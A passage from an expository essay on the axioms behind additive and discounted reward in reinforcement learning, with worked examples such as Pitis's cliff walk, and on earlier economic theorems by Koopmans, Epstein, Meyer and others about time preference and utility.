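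This affects how hard it is to find a good policy. Liu and Koenig report that, without discounting, there is always an optimal policy that uses the same rule at every time step if the rewards are all non-negative or all non-positive. With discounting, every optimal policy may have to change its rule over time. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that a method from 1987 handles the discounted case by optimising a different exponential utility at each step, which gives a policy that depends on time. One can instead settle for the best fixed rule, but *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that earlier learning algorithms for the discounted case were not guaranteed to find it.

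### Discounts from preferences about delay

Bowling and colleagues reach nearly the same formula from an axiom that includes the discount factor explicitly. They begin by expressing a ratio between strengths of preference without using utility numbers. Suppose the agent prefers A to B by α times as much as it prefers C to D:

u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)].

Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + α turns both sides into expected utilities, so the statement is equivalent to an indifference between two lotteries:

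1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ∼ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

Now let the first pair be t·A and t·B, let the second pair be A and B, and write γ(t) for the ratio. The result is temporal γ-indifference, which must hold for all lotteries A and B and every transition t:

q(t·A) + (1−q)B ∼ q(t·B) + (1−q)A, with q = 1/(1+γ(t)).

In words, living through t first multiplies every difference in preference between continuations by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues require γ(t) to lie between 0 and 1. Their Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if

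u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

defines a utility function for them.

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be a history h and let B be the empty history. Taking utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) = 0, this is the formula with r(t) = u(t). Conversely, the formula implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t) for every history h. The left side therefore has the same value for any two histories, and rearranging that equality gives the axiom.

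If h is another copy of t, the formula becomes u(tt) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), which is where the test in the previous section, γ(t) = u(tt)/u(t) − 1, comes from. The algorithm of Bowling and colleagues therefore has to compare only the empty history, the single transitions and their doubles, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. When t itself is worth nothing, we can use any continuation h with non-zero utility instead:

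γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h).

For example, a step of waiting has no value of its own, but if cake is worth 5 now and 4.5 after waiting, the step has a discount factor of 0.9.

The axiom lets us work out what this agent thinks about delay. It will get either cake, worth 5, or a spilled coffee, worth −5, with equal chances, and it has to wait one step before one of them. If the wait comes before the cake, the lottery is worth ½ × 4.5 + ½ × (−5) = −0.25. If the wait comes before the spill, it is worth ½ × (−4.5) + ½ × 5 = 0.25. The agent wants the worse continuation to be the one delayed. In general, delaying A instead of B changes the value of such a lottery by

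½(γ(t) − 1)[u(A) − u(B)],

which is negative when γ(t) is below one and A is the better of the two. When γ(t) = 1 it is always zero, which is the indifference that additivity demands. A factor above one would reverse the preference, and the agent would rather get the bad continuation over with and wait for the good one.

Most people use the special case in which every transition has the same discount factor. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to this case and calls it Fixed Discount Indifference. Bowling and colleagues prefer the general version because it covers episodic tasks, where the factor might be 0.9 during an episode and 0 at its end. But their axiom excludes hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls quickly at first and more slowly later, because no fixed factor per transition can produce that pattern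 when the same transition repeats.

### A discount factor of zero

Bowling and colleagues' axiom, temporal γ-indifference, overlaps with memorylessness but is not equivalent to it, because it excludes multipliers above one, which memorylessness allows. It therefore rules out the agent whose multiplier for coffee is 1.6 and any exponential agent for which some step has a negative score. To compare the two axioms fairly, Bowling and colleagues drop the upper limit and state that, given the vNM axioms, temporal γ-indifference with any non-negative γ(t) is equivalent to memorylessness.

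This is false when γ(t) = 0. Temporal γ-indifference then reduces to t·A ∼ t·B for all A and B, so the agent doesn't care what happens after t. With memorylessness, this implies A ∼ B for all A and B, so both conditions can hold only if the agent is indifferent among all continuations.

For example, a football fan wants the team to score, but a goal after the final whistle doesn't count. If t is the whistle and g is a goal, then g ≻ ε but t·g ∼ t. The fan's preferences can satisfy temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 0, but they aren't memoryless.

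The printed proof works only for positive factors. It starts by assuming γ(t) > 0 and relies on a lemma about equivalent utility functions that also requires a positive factor. So the theorem is correct if we replace "non-negative" with "positive". The correction matters because Bowling and colleagues use zero factors to represent the ends of episodes, which are common in practice. Their Markov Reward Theorem doesn't depend on memorylessness and remains valid when factors can be zero.

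Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) change the definition of memorylessness instead. They require each event either to preserve the ranking of all continuations or to make the agent indifferent among all of them. The football fan satisfies this definition. Events of the second kind are terminal, and are exactly those with multiplier zero.

### Prospects instead of histories

Pitis (2019) proved a similar formula earlier, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, but started from a different kind of outcome. Pitis objected to comparing histories directly. Suppose an agent took a dangerous route and happened to arrive safely. We could judge that history only by what happened, or also by what could have happened. The second judgement depends on what the agent would have done if things had gone wrong, which the history doesn't record. Comparing policies alone doesn't work either,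 because one policy may be better in some starting states and worse in others.

Pitis therefore defined preferences over prospects. A prospect (s, Π) is a state s together with a policy Π that the agent will follow forever after. The policy may depend on what has happened along the way. He also assumed that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or on earlier events. If they do, we can include the relevant part of the past in the state, although this may require infinitely many states.

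His seven axioms are:

- Asymmetry: if the agent strictly prefers p to q, it doesn't strictly prefer q to p.
- Negative transitivity: if it doesn't strictly prefer p to q, or q to r, then it doesn't strictly prefer p to r.
- Independence and continuity, which he states for strict preference. Together with the first two they amount to the vNM axioms.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same process from s, the agent is indifferent between following one and following the other from s.
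- Dynamic consistency: if the agent is about to take action a, it ranks plans for afterwards as it will rank them once it has taken a, before it learns which state has resulted.
- Horizon continuity: following Π for n steps and then switching to another policy has a utility that approaches the utility of following Π for ever, as n grows.

Dynamic consistency plays the part of memorylessness. The utility of "take a in s, then follow Π" and the expected utility of following Π from the next state rank all policies Π in the same way, so each must be a positive affine transformation of the other. Hence

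U(s, take a and then follow Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state, E stands for the expected value, R is a reward and Γ is a positive factor. Pitis doesn't need horizon continuity for this step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler because it adds only one axiom to the vNM axioms and its outcomes form a countable set. They also settle Pitis's question about the dangerous route by assuming that the agent's preferences are about what happened and that risk enters only through lotteries. Prospects can represent concern about what might have happened, but Pitis acknowledges that it is hard to ask anyone about them. A real agent only chooses between prospects that begin in its current state, so he imagines comparing different states from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if the agent or its designer didn't yet know where it would start.

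### The cliff example

Pitis used a walk along a cliff to show that a fixed discount factor can misrepresent preferences that satisfy all seven axioms. Low, middle and high paths run parallel along the cliff. The agent walks forever in one direction. At any step it can jump down one level, but can never climb back up. The table gives the agent's utilities for seven walks and their values under a model with one reward for each state and action and a discount factor of 0.9.

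| Walk | Utility | Value with a fixed factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle for one step, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, jump to middle and then to low | 70 | 70 |
| High for one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| High for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle for ever | 0 | −20 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the first five walks determine the rewards. Staying on the middle path for one step and then jumping is worth 70, and jumping at once is worth 80, so the reward for staying must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. For the high path, it is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on a path forever is worth ten times its reward per step, so the high path gets −30 and the middle path −20. The agent actually values the high path 50 more than the middle path, but the model gives the middle path the higher value.

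Choosing a different fixed discount factor doesn't help. For any γ below one, the reward is 70 − 80γ for staying on the middle path and 60 − 70γ for staying on the high path. The difference is 10(1 − γ), and its discounted sum over an endless walk is exactly 10 in favour of the middle path. At γ = 1 both rewards are −10, so both totals fall without limit.

Pitis's formula can match all seven utilities by giving each action its own factor:

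| Action | Reward, fixed factor of 0.9 | Reward R | Factor Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on low | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on middle | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on high | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying on the high path forever is now worth 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50. Delaying the jump by one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. Each step on the high path gives a reward of 25 but halves the weight of all later rewards.

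How much the error matters depends on what the model is for. Under both models, the agent should get to the low path as soon as possible, and Pitis proved that a model with a fixed factor can always reproduce the utility of the best policy. The error causes trouble when the agent can't find or carry out the best policy. If someone fenced off the jumps, an agent trained on the fixed-factor model would prefer starting on the wrong path.

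### Why a factor may exceed one

Pitis's factor Γ only has to be positive. Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein limited it to at most one by assuming that every conceivable sequence has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If a step had a factor above one, putting more and more copies of it in front of some other sequence would make the utility grow without limit.

Pitis replied that many conceivable sequences can't occur. In chess, White can't play the pawn move e4 on every turn, so it makes no sense to ask how much a player would value doing so. His axioms apply only to prospects, and a step with a large factor causes no trouble if the agent can't repeat it reliably.

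He changed the cliff example to demonstrate this. An agent that tries to stay on the high path now slips down to the middle path half of the time, and the factor for trying is 1.2. Let U be the utility of trying to stay on the high path and, after a slip, jumping to the low path at once, which is worth 80. Then

U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80) = 73 + 0.6U,

so U = 182.5. A walk that stayed on the high path for ever would collect 25 + 30 + 36 + …, which is infinite, but it has probability zero. The factor raises the importance of the future by a fifth at each step, while the chance of still being on the high path falls by half. Together they multiply later rewards by 0.6. Horizon continuity requires this kind of discounting on average over the long run, but it puts no limit on a single step.

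The theorem of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allows multipliers greater than one because its outcomes are finite histories, so every sum has finitely many terms.

### When only the destination matters

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also introduced path-obliviousness, a stronger axiom than additivity that leads to a simpler utility function. It resembles additivity, but it allows us to replace whole histories in the two equally probable parts, and even their common starting state, as long as the probabilities of the final states remain the same. Two histories with the same start and the same end are therefore equally good, whatever route they take.

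Together with the vNM axioms, and if every state is reachable from some state s₀, path-obliviousness holds exactly when there is a function φ of states, called a potential, such that a history from s to s′ has utility

u(h) = φ(s′) − φ(s).

The proof starts from additive rewards, which path-obliviousness guarantees. φ(s₀) can be any value, and φ(s) is defined as φ(s₀) plus the utility of any route from s₀ to s. The choice of route doesn't matter because all such routes have the same utility. If the hall has potential 0, the kitchen 2 and the balcony 5, going from the kitchen to the balcony is worth 3 by any route, and a round trip is worth 0.

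Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as activities in which only the result matters. But in gymnastics, diving and figure skating, the judges score the whole performance. An additive agent can care about the performance as long as each part of the performance has a separate value.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

An additive agent can still behave as if it discounted the future, if the process it lives in may stop. Suppose that coffee has a reward of 4 and cake a reward of 6, and that after each step the process ends with probability 0.1. An agent that plans to have coffee and then cake faces the lottery 0.1a + 0.9ab. Its expected utility is

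0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4.

With cake first, the agent expects 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. A discount factor of 0.9 gave the same two values when both steps were certain. The agent chooses to have the cake first, although it has no preference about the order itself.

If the process already has some chance of stopping, the two risks combine. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the formula

new stopping probability = 1 − γ(1 − old stopping probability).

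If γ = 0.9 and the process originally stopped with probability 0.2, it must now continue with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the new stopping probability is 0.28. The stopping probability can also vary between transitions. If the process stops after transition t with probability 1 − γ(t), the undiscounted sum has the same expected value as the discounted sum in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. This works only when γ(t) is at most one, because a chance of stopping can't increase the weight of later rewards.

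The two agents make the same choices while there is a risk of stopping, but their preferences differ. If we guarantee that nothing will interrupt them, the additive agent becomes indifferent between coffee first and cake first, while the discounting agent still wants the cake first. Additivity is a condition on preferences over histories, and the chance of stopping is part of the environment, so an agent that puts less weight on later rewards in practice may still satisfy additivity.

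## Earlier theorems in economics on additive and discounted utility

Economists derived additive and discounted utilities from axioms decades before Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh did. Most of them studied streams, such as what a household consumes each year. A stream is a list with one entry for every date, even if the entry is nothing, whereas a history can have any length. A condition that gives every transition in a history a weight of one can therefore leave the dates in a stream with different weights.

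### Stationarity for sure streams

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked whether a preference for having good things sooner follows from simpler assumptions. He considered infinite streams without any risk. His best-known assumption is stationarity: for every entry c and all streams x and y,

cx ≽ cy if and only if x ≽ y.

Here cx is the stream that starts with c, followed by x delayed by one period. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of a planner who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, and who must therefore also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

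Stationarity is memorylessness without lotteries. It implies only that the utility of cx is an increasing function of the utility of x. This can be any increasing function, and it can depend on c. Becker and Boyd credit Koopmans and his collaborators with the foundations of the theory of such "recursive" utilities. Because memorylessness also covers lotteries, it implies that the function must be linear, with the form r(c) + m(c)u(x).

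A discounted sum requires one more condition. If an agent would rather start with c and then d than with c′ and then d′, it must do so whatever comes afterwards. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, proved that this condition and stationarity, along with some technical conditions, hold exactly when the agent ranks streams by

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

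for some fixed ρ strictly between 0 and 1.

The technical conditions fix a flaw in Koopmans's work. He applied his axioms to every possible stream, which unintentionally forces u to be bounded. Suppose instead that u has no upper limit, and let ρ = ½. Then there is a stream whose entries have utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each entry contributes 2 after discounting, so the total is infinite, and the formula can't rank this stream below a better one.

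Bleichrodt and colleagues leave such streams out using a test that mentions only preferences, because excluding every stream with an infinite total would use the utility function in an argument meant to derive it. A stream x passes if the agent finds it exactly as good as some constant stream, and if its distant future hardly matters, in the sense that if the agent prefers x to a constant stream β, it still does when β replaces everything in x after any sufficiently late date (and likewise if it prefers β).

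### Additive independence

For choices under risk, the central condition came from work on rating people and products. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most rating procedures rely on some notion of independence between attributes, often implicitly, but that nobody had satisfactorily defined it in terms of gambles. He gave a definition for product sets, in which every combination of attribute values is a possible outcome.

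The condition is now known as additive independence. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* defines it as indifference between any two lotteries with the same probability distribution for each attribute, even if the lotteries combine the attributes differently. The condition holds exactly when utility is a sum of functions, one for each attribute.

A single comparison is enough to derive the sum. With three attributes, choose reference values x⁰, y⁰ and z⁰ and set u(x⁰, y⁰, z⁰) = 0. One lottery yields (x, y, z) with probability ⅓ and (x⁰, y⁰, z⁰) otherwise. The other yields (x, y⁰, z⁰), (x⁰, y, z⁰) or (x⁰, y⁰, z), each with probability ⅓. Both give a one-third chance of x, a one-third chance of y and a one-third chance of z, so the agent is indifferent. Equating the expected utilities and multiplying by three gives

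u(x, y, z) = u(x, y⁰, z⁰) + u(x⁰, y, z⁰) + u(x⁰, y⁰, z).

With n attributes the probabilities are 1/n and the argument is the same.

The University of Toronto's lecture also gives a version for attributes that interact. Utility is then a sum over overlapping groups of attributes. For a car, one group might be colour and number of doors, and another might be number of doors and power. The agent must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each *group* the same probabilities. If the groups were pairs of neighbouring dates, coffee could raise the value of cake on the next date but not on later ones.

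Robert Pollak derived the additive form in another way in 1967. *[Paper Note] Additive von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions* (2024) summarises his two theorems. Both concern an agent choosing between two fair coin tosses, each of which gives one stream on heads and another on tails.

- Strong additivity: if the two heads streams have the same entry at date k, replacing that entry by another in both streams never changes the choice. This holds exactly when utility is additive.
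- Weak additivity: the same, but only when all four streams share the entry at date k. This holds exactly when utility is additive or an exponential function of a sum.

The strong axiom is additivity for fixed dates. It replaces an entry on only one side of the coin, so the other side can be used to measure strength of preference. The weak axiom replaces the entry on both sides, so the measure changes too. Pollak's proof first shows that utility must have the form G(S), where S is a sum with one term per date, and then that G″/G′ is constant, so G is linear or exponential. The exponential agent from the previous section satisfies the weak axiom but not the strong one.

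### The multiplicative form and correlation aversion

Utility independence is a weaker condition than additive independence. One attribute is utility independent of another if the agent's ranking of lotteries over the first doesn't depend on the value at which the second is fixed. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) covers the case in which this independence is mutual. Utility is then either a sum or a product, and the derivation for two attributes is short.

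Let x be the entry at the first date and y the entry at the second. Set u(x⁰, y⁰) = 0, and write f(x) = u(x, y⁰) and g(y) = u(x⁰, y).

1. The ranking of lotteries over y doesn't depend on x. By the uniqueness of expected utility, u(x, y) = f(x) + b(x)g(y) for some positive b(x).
2. The ranking of lotteries over x doesn't depend on y, so u(x, y) = g(y) + d(y)f(x) for some positive d(y).
3. Equating these gives [b(x) − 1]/f(x) = [d(y) − 1]/g(y) wherever f(x) and g(y) are not zero. The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both equal a constant k.
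4. Therefore u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + kf(x)g(y).

If k = 0, utility is additive. Otherwise we can rewrite the formula as a product:

1 + ku(x, y) = [1 + kf(x)][1 + kg(y)].

Additive independence rules out the product term because it requires the agent to be indifferent between ½(x, y) + ½(x⁰, y⁰) and ½(x, y⁰) + ½(x⁰, y). The expected utilities of these lotteries differ by ½kf(x)g(y), so k must be zero.

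This applies to the coffee-and-cake agents if we treat "coffee or nothing" and "cake or nothing" as two attributes. The agent with utilities 2, 5 and 10 has k = 0.3, because 2 + 5 + 0.3 × 2 × 5 = 10. The agent with utilities 6, 5 and 4 fails even utility independence, because its multiplier for coffee would have to be negative.

Step 1 on its own corresponds to memorylessness, which requires the future to be independent of the past but not the other way round.

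| What the agent ignores | Utility over two dates | Counterpart for histories |
|---|---|---|
| The past, when ranking lotteries over the future | f(x) + b(x)g(y) | Memorylessness |
| Either date, when ranking lotteries over the other | f(x) + g(y) + kf(x)g(y) | Memorylessness and its mirror image |
| How the entries at the two dates pair up | f(x) + g(y) | Meyer's condition |

The sign of k shows how the agent feels about getting good things together. Suppose x is better than x⁰ and y is better than y⁰. An agent is correlation averse if it strictly prefers ½(x, y⁰) + ½(x⁰, y) to ½(x, y) + ½(x⁰, y⁰). It would rather have one good thing for certain than gamble on getting both or neither. Scott Richard introduced this concept in 1975 as multivariate risk aversion, and experimenters have since measured it in people. It differs from ordinary risk aversion because neither lottery is riskier at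 any single date. In the formula above, the agent is indifferent when k is zero and correlation averse when k is negative, as it is for the exponential agent, which has k = −1.

### Why each date can have its own weight

Richard Meyer's condition, from a chapter in Keeney and Raiffa's book, is additive independence for a sequence cut into two parts:

½(h₁·h₃) + ½(h₂·h₄) ∼ ½(h₁·h₄) + ½(h₂·h₃).

Given the vNM axioms, this condition is equivalent to additivity for histories. Meyer, however, considered time series of real numbers, where every entry has a date. There the condition doesn't make the weights equal. Suppose an agent values coffee at 4 and cake at 6, and counts whatever happens on Tuesday half as much as what happens on Monday. It compares two fair coin tosses:

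- coffee on Monday and cake on Tuesday, or nothing on either day: ½ × (4 + 3) = 3.5
- coffee on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, or nothing on Monday and cake on Tuesday: ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5

The agent discounts but is still indifferent, as additive independence requires. The cake comes on Tuesday in both tosses, so it has the same weight in both.

If we describe the same agent with histories, the first toss becomes ½ab + ½ε and is still worth 3.5. The second becomes ½a + ½b. Separating the cake from the coffee has moved the cake to the first step, where it gets its full value of 6, so this toss is worth 5 and the agent is no longer indifferent. Discounting can violate Meyer's condition on histories because removing a step brings the later steps closer, whereas changing one entry in a stream leaves the others in place.

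Economists who want a constant discount factor need another condition to relate the dates. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that Meyer and several others first derived separate weights for each period, then added conditions to obtain discounted utility. Stationarity is enough for the second stage. If utility is v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …, and moving everything one date later preserves the ranking, then, apart from constants, v₂ must be ρ times v₁, v₃ must be ρ times v₂, and so on. Neither stage requires ρ to be one.

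### Histories do not form a product set

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say they needed stronger axioms than the earlier theorems because many combinations of transitions are impossible. A lottery might yield either "hall to kitchen, kitchen to garden" or "hall to balcony, balcony to roof". We can't swap the second transitions, because someone in the kitchen can't go from the balcony to the roof. Meyer's condition therefore applies to histories only when both prefixes end in the state where both continuations start.

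Varying lengths are the other obstacle, and we can try to remove it by filling short histories with blank steps. Ignore states for a moment and give every history exactly ten steps, some of which may be blank. This is a product set, so additive independence gives a sum

v₁(t₁) + v₂(t₂) + … + v₁₀(t₁₀),

where a blank step counts as zero. The weights can still vary from one position to the next. But if blanks really stand for the absence of a step, then "cake, blank" and "blank, cake" are the same history. This makes v₁ = v₂, and the same argument for later positions makes all ten functions equal.

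So unit discounting follows from additive independence plus the assumption that blank time makes no difference. If the agent notices the time passing, the wait is a transition with its own reward. An additive agent can dislike that transition, but its dislike must be the same whether the later reward is small or large.

### Bounded utility and discount factors below one

According to Pitis, Matthew Sobel remarked in 2013 that most axiomatic arguments for discounting assume there is no risk. One exception is Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*. Its outcomes are infinite streams of consumption, with every entry between zero and some maximum. The agent ranks lotteries over these streams, and Epstein made four assumptions:

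- The agent is not indifferent among all streams.
- There is some level of consumption that the agent can put in front of any two lotteries, delaying both by one period, without changing their ranking.
- If this is true for one level of consumption, it is true for every level.
- The agent has a continuous von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

The two middle assumptions together amount to memorylessness. The result is

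u(cy) = v(c) + B(c)u(y), with 0 < B(c) < 1.

This is the formula for memoryless preferences with an upper limit on the multiplier. The discount factor B(c) can vary with consumption. If it falls as consumption rises, higher consumption in one year reduces the weight of all later years. Epstein shows that the agent is then correlation averse, assuming also that utility increases with consumption.

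A fixed discount factor requires a fifth assumption, that the ranking of lotteries over the first two periods doesn't depend on what follows. Epstein proved that utility is then the sum of αᵗv(cₜ) for some α strictly between 0 and 1. Independence for the first period alone would not be enough. Epstein also pointed out that, because the horizon is infinite, his assumptions rule out the multiplicative form that Pollak's weak axiom allows.

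B(c) cannot exceed one because utility is bounded, as any continuous function on Epstein's set of streams must be. Putting n copies of c in front of two streams multiplies the difference in their utilities by B(c)ⁿ. If B(c) were above one and the two utilities differed, that difference would grow without limit as n increased.

Meyer stopped there, but Epstein also rules out a factor of exactly one. Let c* be the stream that repeats c forever. If B(c) = 1, then u(c*) = v(c) + u(c*), so v(c) = 0 and putting c in front of a stream never changes its utility. Now take any stream y and put n copies of c in front of it. These streams all have utility u(y), and they approach c* as n grows, because Epstein's notion of distance gives little weight to the distant future. By continuity, u(y) = u(c*) for every y, so the agent would be indifferent among all streams, which contradicts the opening assumption.

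Epstein concludes that uncertainty contributes to impatience, because Koopmans had established impatience only for some streams, whereas Epstein's result covers all of them. That seems only half right, since the lotteries make the formula linear, but bounded utility keeps the factor below one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also use lotteries but don't require bounded utility, and their multipliers can exceed one. An additive agent can't have bounded utility if it can repeat a transition with a non-zero reward indefinitely, since n repetitions are worth n times that reward.

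Pitis objects to the unlimited copies of c, replying that it makes no sense to value impossible sequences of chess moves. He adds that the objection would hold even if we required every plausible trajectory to have bounded utility, because endless repetition of one step needn't be plausible. This is convincing for chess, but less so for Epstein's subject, because a household can consume the same amount every year.

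In *Discounting Axioms Imply Risk Neutrality* (2013), Sobel derived a stronger conclusion for streams of numbers, such as payments. His axioms make preferences depend only on present value, the discounted total. If the agent also maximises expected utility, its utility must be a straight-line function of that total. Additivity over histories makes an agent risk neutral only about total *reward*, so the agent may still be cautious about money if receiving $100 has less than ten times the reward of receiving $10.

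These authors all take the probabilities as given. In *Choquet expected utility across time*, Bastianello and Faro (2019) instead follow Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities from preferences. They show that a strong form of stationarity characterises discounted expected utility in that setting. A weaker form, which takes hedging into account, allows other attitudes to uncertainty.

### When the agent learns the outcome

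Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent gets cake on Friday. Someone could toss the coin on Monday and announce the result, or wait until Friday. If histories record only what the agent eats, both arrangements are the same lottery, ½b + ½ε, so the agent has to be indifferent between them, though many people would prefer one to the other.

David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory for such preferences in 1978. They replaced ordinary lotteries with temporal lotteries, which also specify when each uncertainty is resolved. Today's utility is a function W of tomorrow's expected utility, and W can be curved. Suppose cake is worth 10, nothing is worth 0, and W(v) = v²/10. If the coin has not landed by the end of today, tomorrow's expected utility is 5, so today's utility is W(5) = 2.5. If the agent already knows the result, today's utility is either W(10) = 10 or W(0) = 0, which averages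 5, so the agent prefers to know early. If W curved the other way, the agent would prefer to wait, and if W were a straight line, the agent would be indifferent.

Pitis compares his prospects to temporal lotteries because both leave the uncertainty unresolved. But his formula is linear in expected future utility, as are the formulas for memoryless and additive preferences, so it has no curvature to produce a preference for learning the outcome early or late.

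We can partly avoid the problem by including the news in the history. Hearing the result is an observation, so "hears on Monday, eats on Friday" can be a different history from "hears and eats on Friday", and an additive agent can attach a reward to hearing early. That reward can't depend on how uncertain the agent was beforehand, because a history includes what happened but not how likely it was. Someone who would pay to hear the result of a fair toss, but not of a toss that was almost certain to come up heads, may have no utility function over histories.

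## What happens when histories never end

The additivity theorem covers only finite histories, but many tasks have no last step. A heating system runs for as long as the building stands, and people usually model it as running forever. Without discounting, an endless history often has no finite total reward. One coffee a day and two coffees a day both add up to infinity if they continue forever.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless history as the limit of the utility of its first n steps as n grows. They acknowledge that this limit may not exist, and their result about optimal policies for memoryless agents assumes that it does.

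### Comparing longer and longer beginnings

Bowling and colleagues rank endless policies without giving them utilities. Under their rule, an agent weakly prefers policy A to policy B if and only if there is a number N such that, for every n ≥ N, it weakly prefers the first n steps under A to the first n steps under B. For an additive agent, this means that Vₙ(A) ≥ Vₙ(B) from some step onwards, where Vₙ is a policy's expected sum of rewards over the first n steps. If each coffee is worth 1, the agent now prefers two coffees a day to one, because 2n is greater than n.

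An appendix to their paper shows that the higher average reward is always preferred under this rule. The average μ(A) is the limit of Vₙ(A)/n. Suppose μ(A) = 2 and μ(B) = 1. From some step onwards, Vₙ(A)/n stays above 1.5 and Vₙ(B)/n stays below 1.5, so Vₙ(A) is greater than Vₙ(B). The same argument works for any two different averages, using the point halfway between them. A head start for B doesn't change the result. If A earns 2 per step and B earns 1 per step plus an initial bonus of 1,000, A overtakes B after 1,000 steps.

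If two policies have equal averages, their biases can break the tie. A policy's bias is the limit of Vₙ(A) − nμ(A), the amount it collects beyond its average. A policy that yields 5 on the first day and 1 on every later day has a bias of 4, so it beats a policy that yields 1 every day, which has a bias of 0.

### Which axioms survive

Transitivity still holds, because if A's reward sum is at least B's from step 100 on, and B's is at least C's from step 200 on, then A's is at least C's from step 200 on. Independence also holds, because mixing both policies with a third multiplies the difference between their sums by a positive number.

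Completeness fails. Suppose policy A yields rewards of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, …, so that its sums are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, while policy B yields nothing. The agent prefers A if it looks at an odd number of steps and B if it looks at an even number. Neither policy stays ahead, so the rule leaves them unranked. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose A if we added a bonus of ½ at the start. Here the bonus would change A's sums to 1½, −½, 1½, −½, …, and the policies would still be unranked.

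Continuity fails as well. Let A yield one unit per step, B a single gain of 5, and C nothing. The sums after n steps are n, 5 and 0, so the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires a break-even probability p at which a gamble that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, is as good as B. The gamble is worse than B at p = 0, but at p = 0.001 its expected sum is 0.001n, which passes 5 after 5,000 steps and makes it better. The same happens for any positive p after 5/p steps, so there is no break-even point.

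Preferences over endless policies can therefore violate the vNM axioms even when preferences over finite histories satisfy them. In the second example, a list of two numbers can replace the utility, with the average first and the bias second, giving (1, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* derived such lists for agents that violate continuity, but here the agent's preferences over finite histories satisfy continuity.

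Additivity also fails. Suppose an agent faces A (one unit of reward per step) or C (no reward) with equal chances, and must place a transition t before one of them. Additivity would make it indifferent about which. But over the first n steps, putting t before A is worth ½[r(t) + n − 1], while putting it before C is worth ½n + ½r(t). The second is always ½ more, because putting t before A pushes one step of A beyond the first n. The agent therefore prefers to delay the worse continuation, as a discounting agent would, even though each of its rewards has weight one.

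Changing the rule can't preserve both additivity and real-valued utilities. A cup of coffee followed by endless coffee is the same history as endless coffee, so if utilities were additive and real-valued, the first cup would be worth nothing.

The exact wording of the rule causes a further problem, even with discounting. Let γ = ½, and let B now be a single gain of 1. Policy A, which gains one unit per step, has a discounted total of 2, so a fair toss between A and nothing has the same expected total as B. But after n steps the toss is worth only 1 − (½)ⁿ, so the agent strictly prefers B. If the probability of A is even slightly above ½, the agent strictly prefers the gamble, so again no probability makes it indifferent between the two.

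*An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) uses a version of the rule that avoids this by ignoring any shortfall that shrinks to zero. With bounded rewards and a fixed discount factor below one, this version ranks policies by their expected discounted totals, and all four vNM axioms hold. It doesn't help with the two undiscounted examples.

### Axioms about the distant future

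Pitis handles endless policies with an axiom called horizon continuity. Under this axiom, if an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility must approach that of never switching as n grows. This excludes both examples instead of ranking them. An agent that collects one unit per step for n steps and nothing afterward has utility n, which has no finite limit. For the policy with swinging sums, the utilities alternate between 1 and −1, so they have no limit either.

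Horizon continuity also excludes a less dramatic case. Suppose an additive agent can eat a cake worth 6 or wait, and each day of waiting is worth 0. Waiting for n days and then eating is worth 6 for every n, but waiting forever is worth 0. The axiom would require the value of waiting n days and then eating to approach the value of waiting forever as n grows.

Pitis uses the axiom to prove that if an optimal policy exists, then some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step. Applying the optimal policy's first rule once more before starting the policy can't make things worse, and neither can applying it n more times. Horizon continuity then extends this from every finite n to applying the rule forever. The cake example shows why this last step needs an axiom. Waiting one day and then eating the cake is optimal, but waiting forever is the worst policy.

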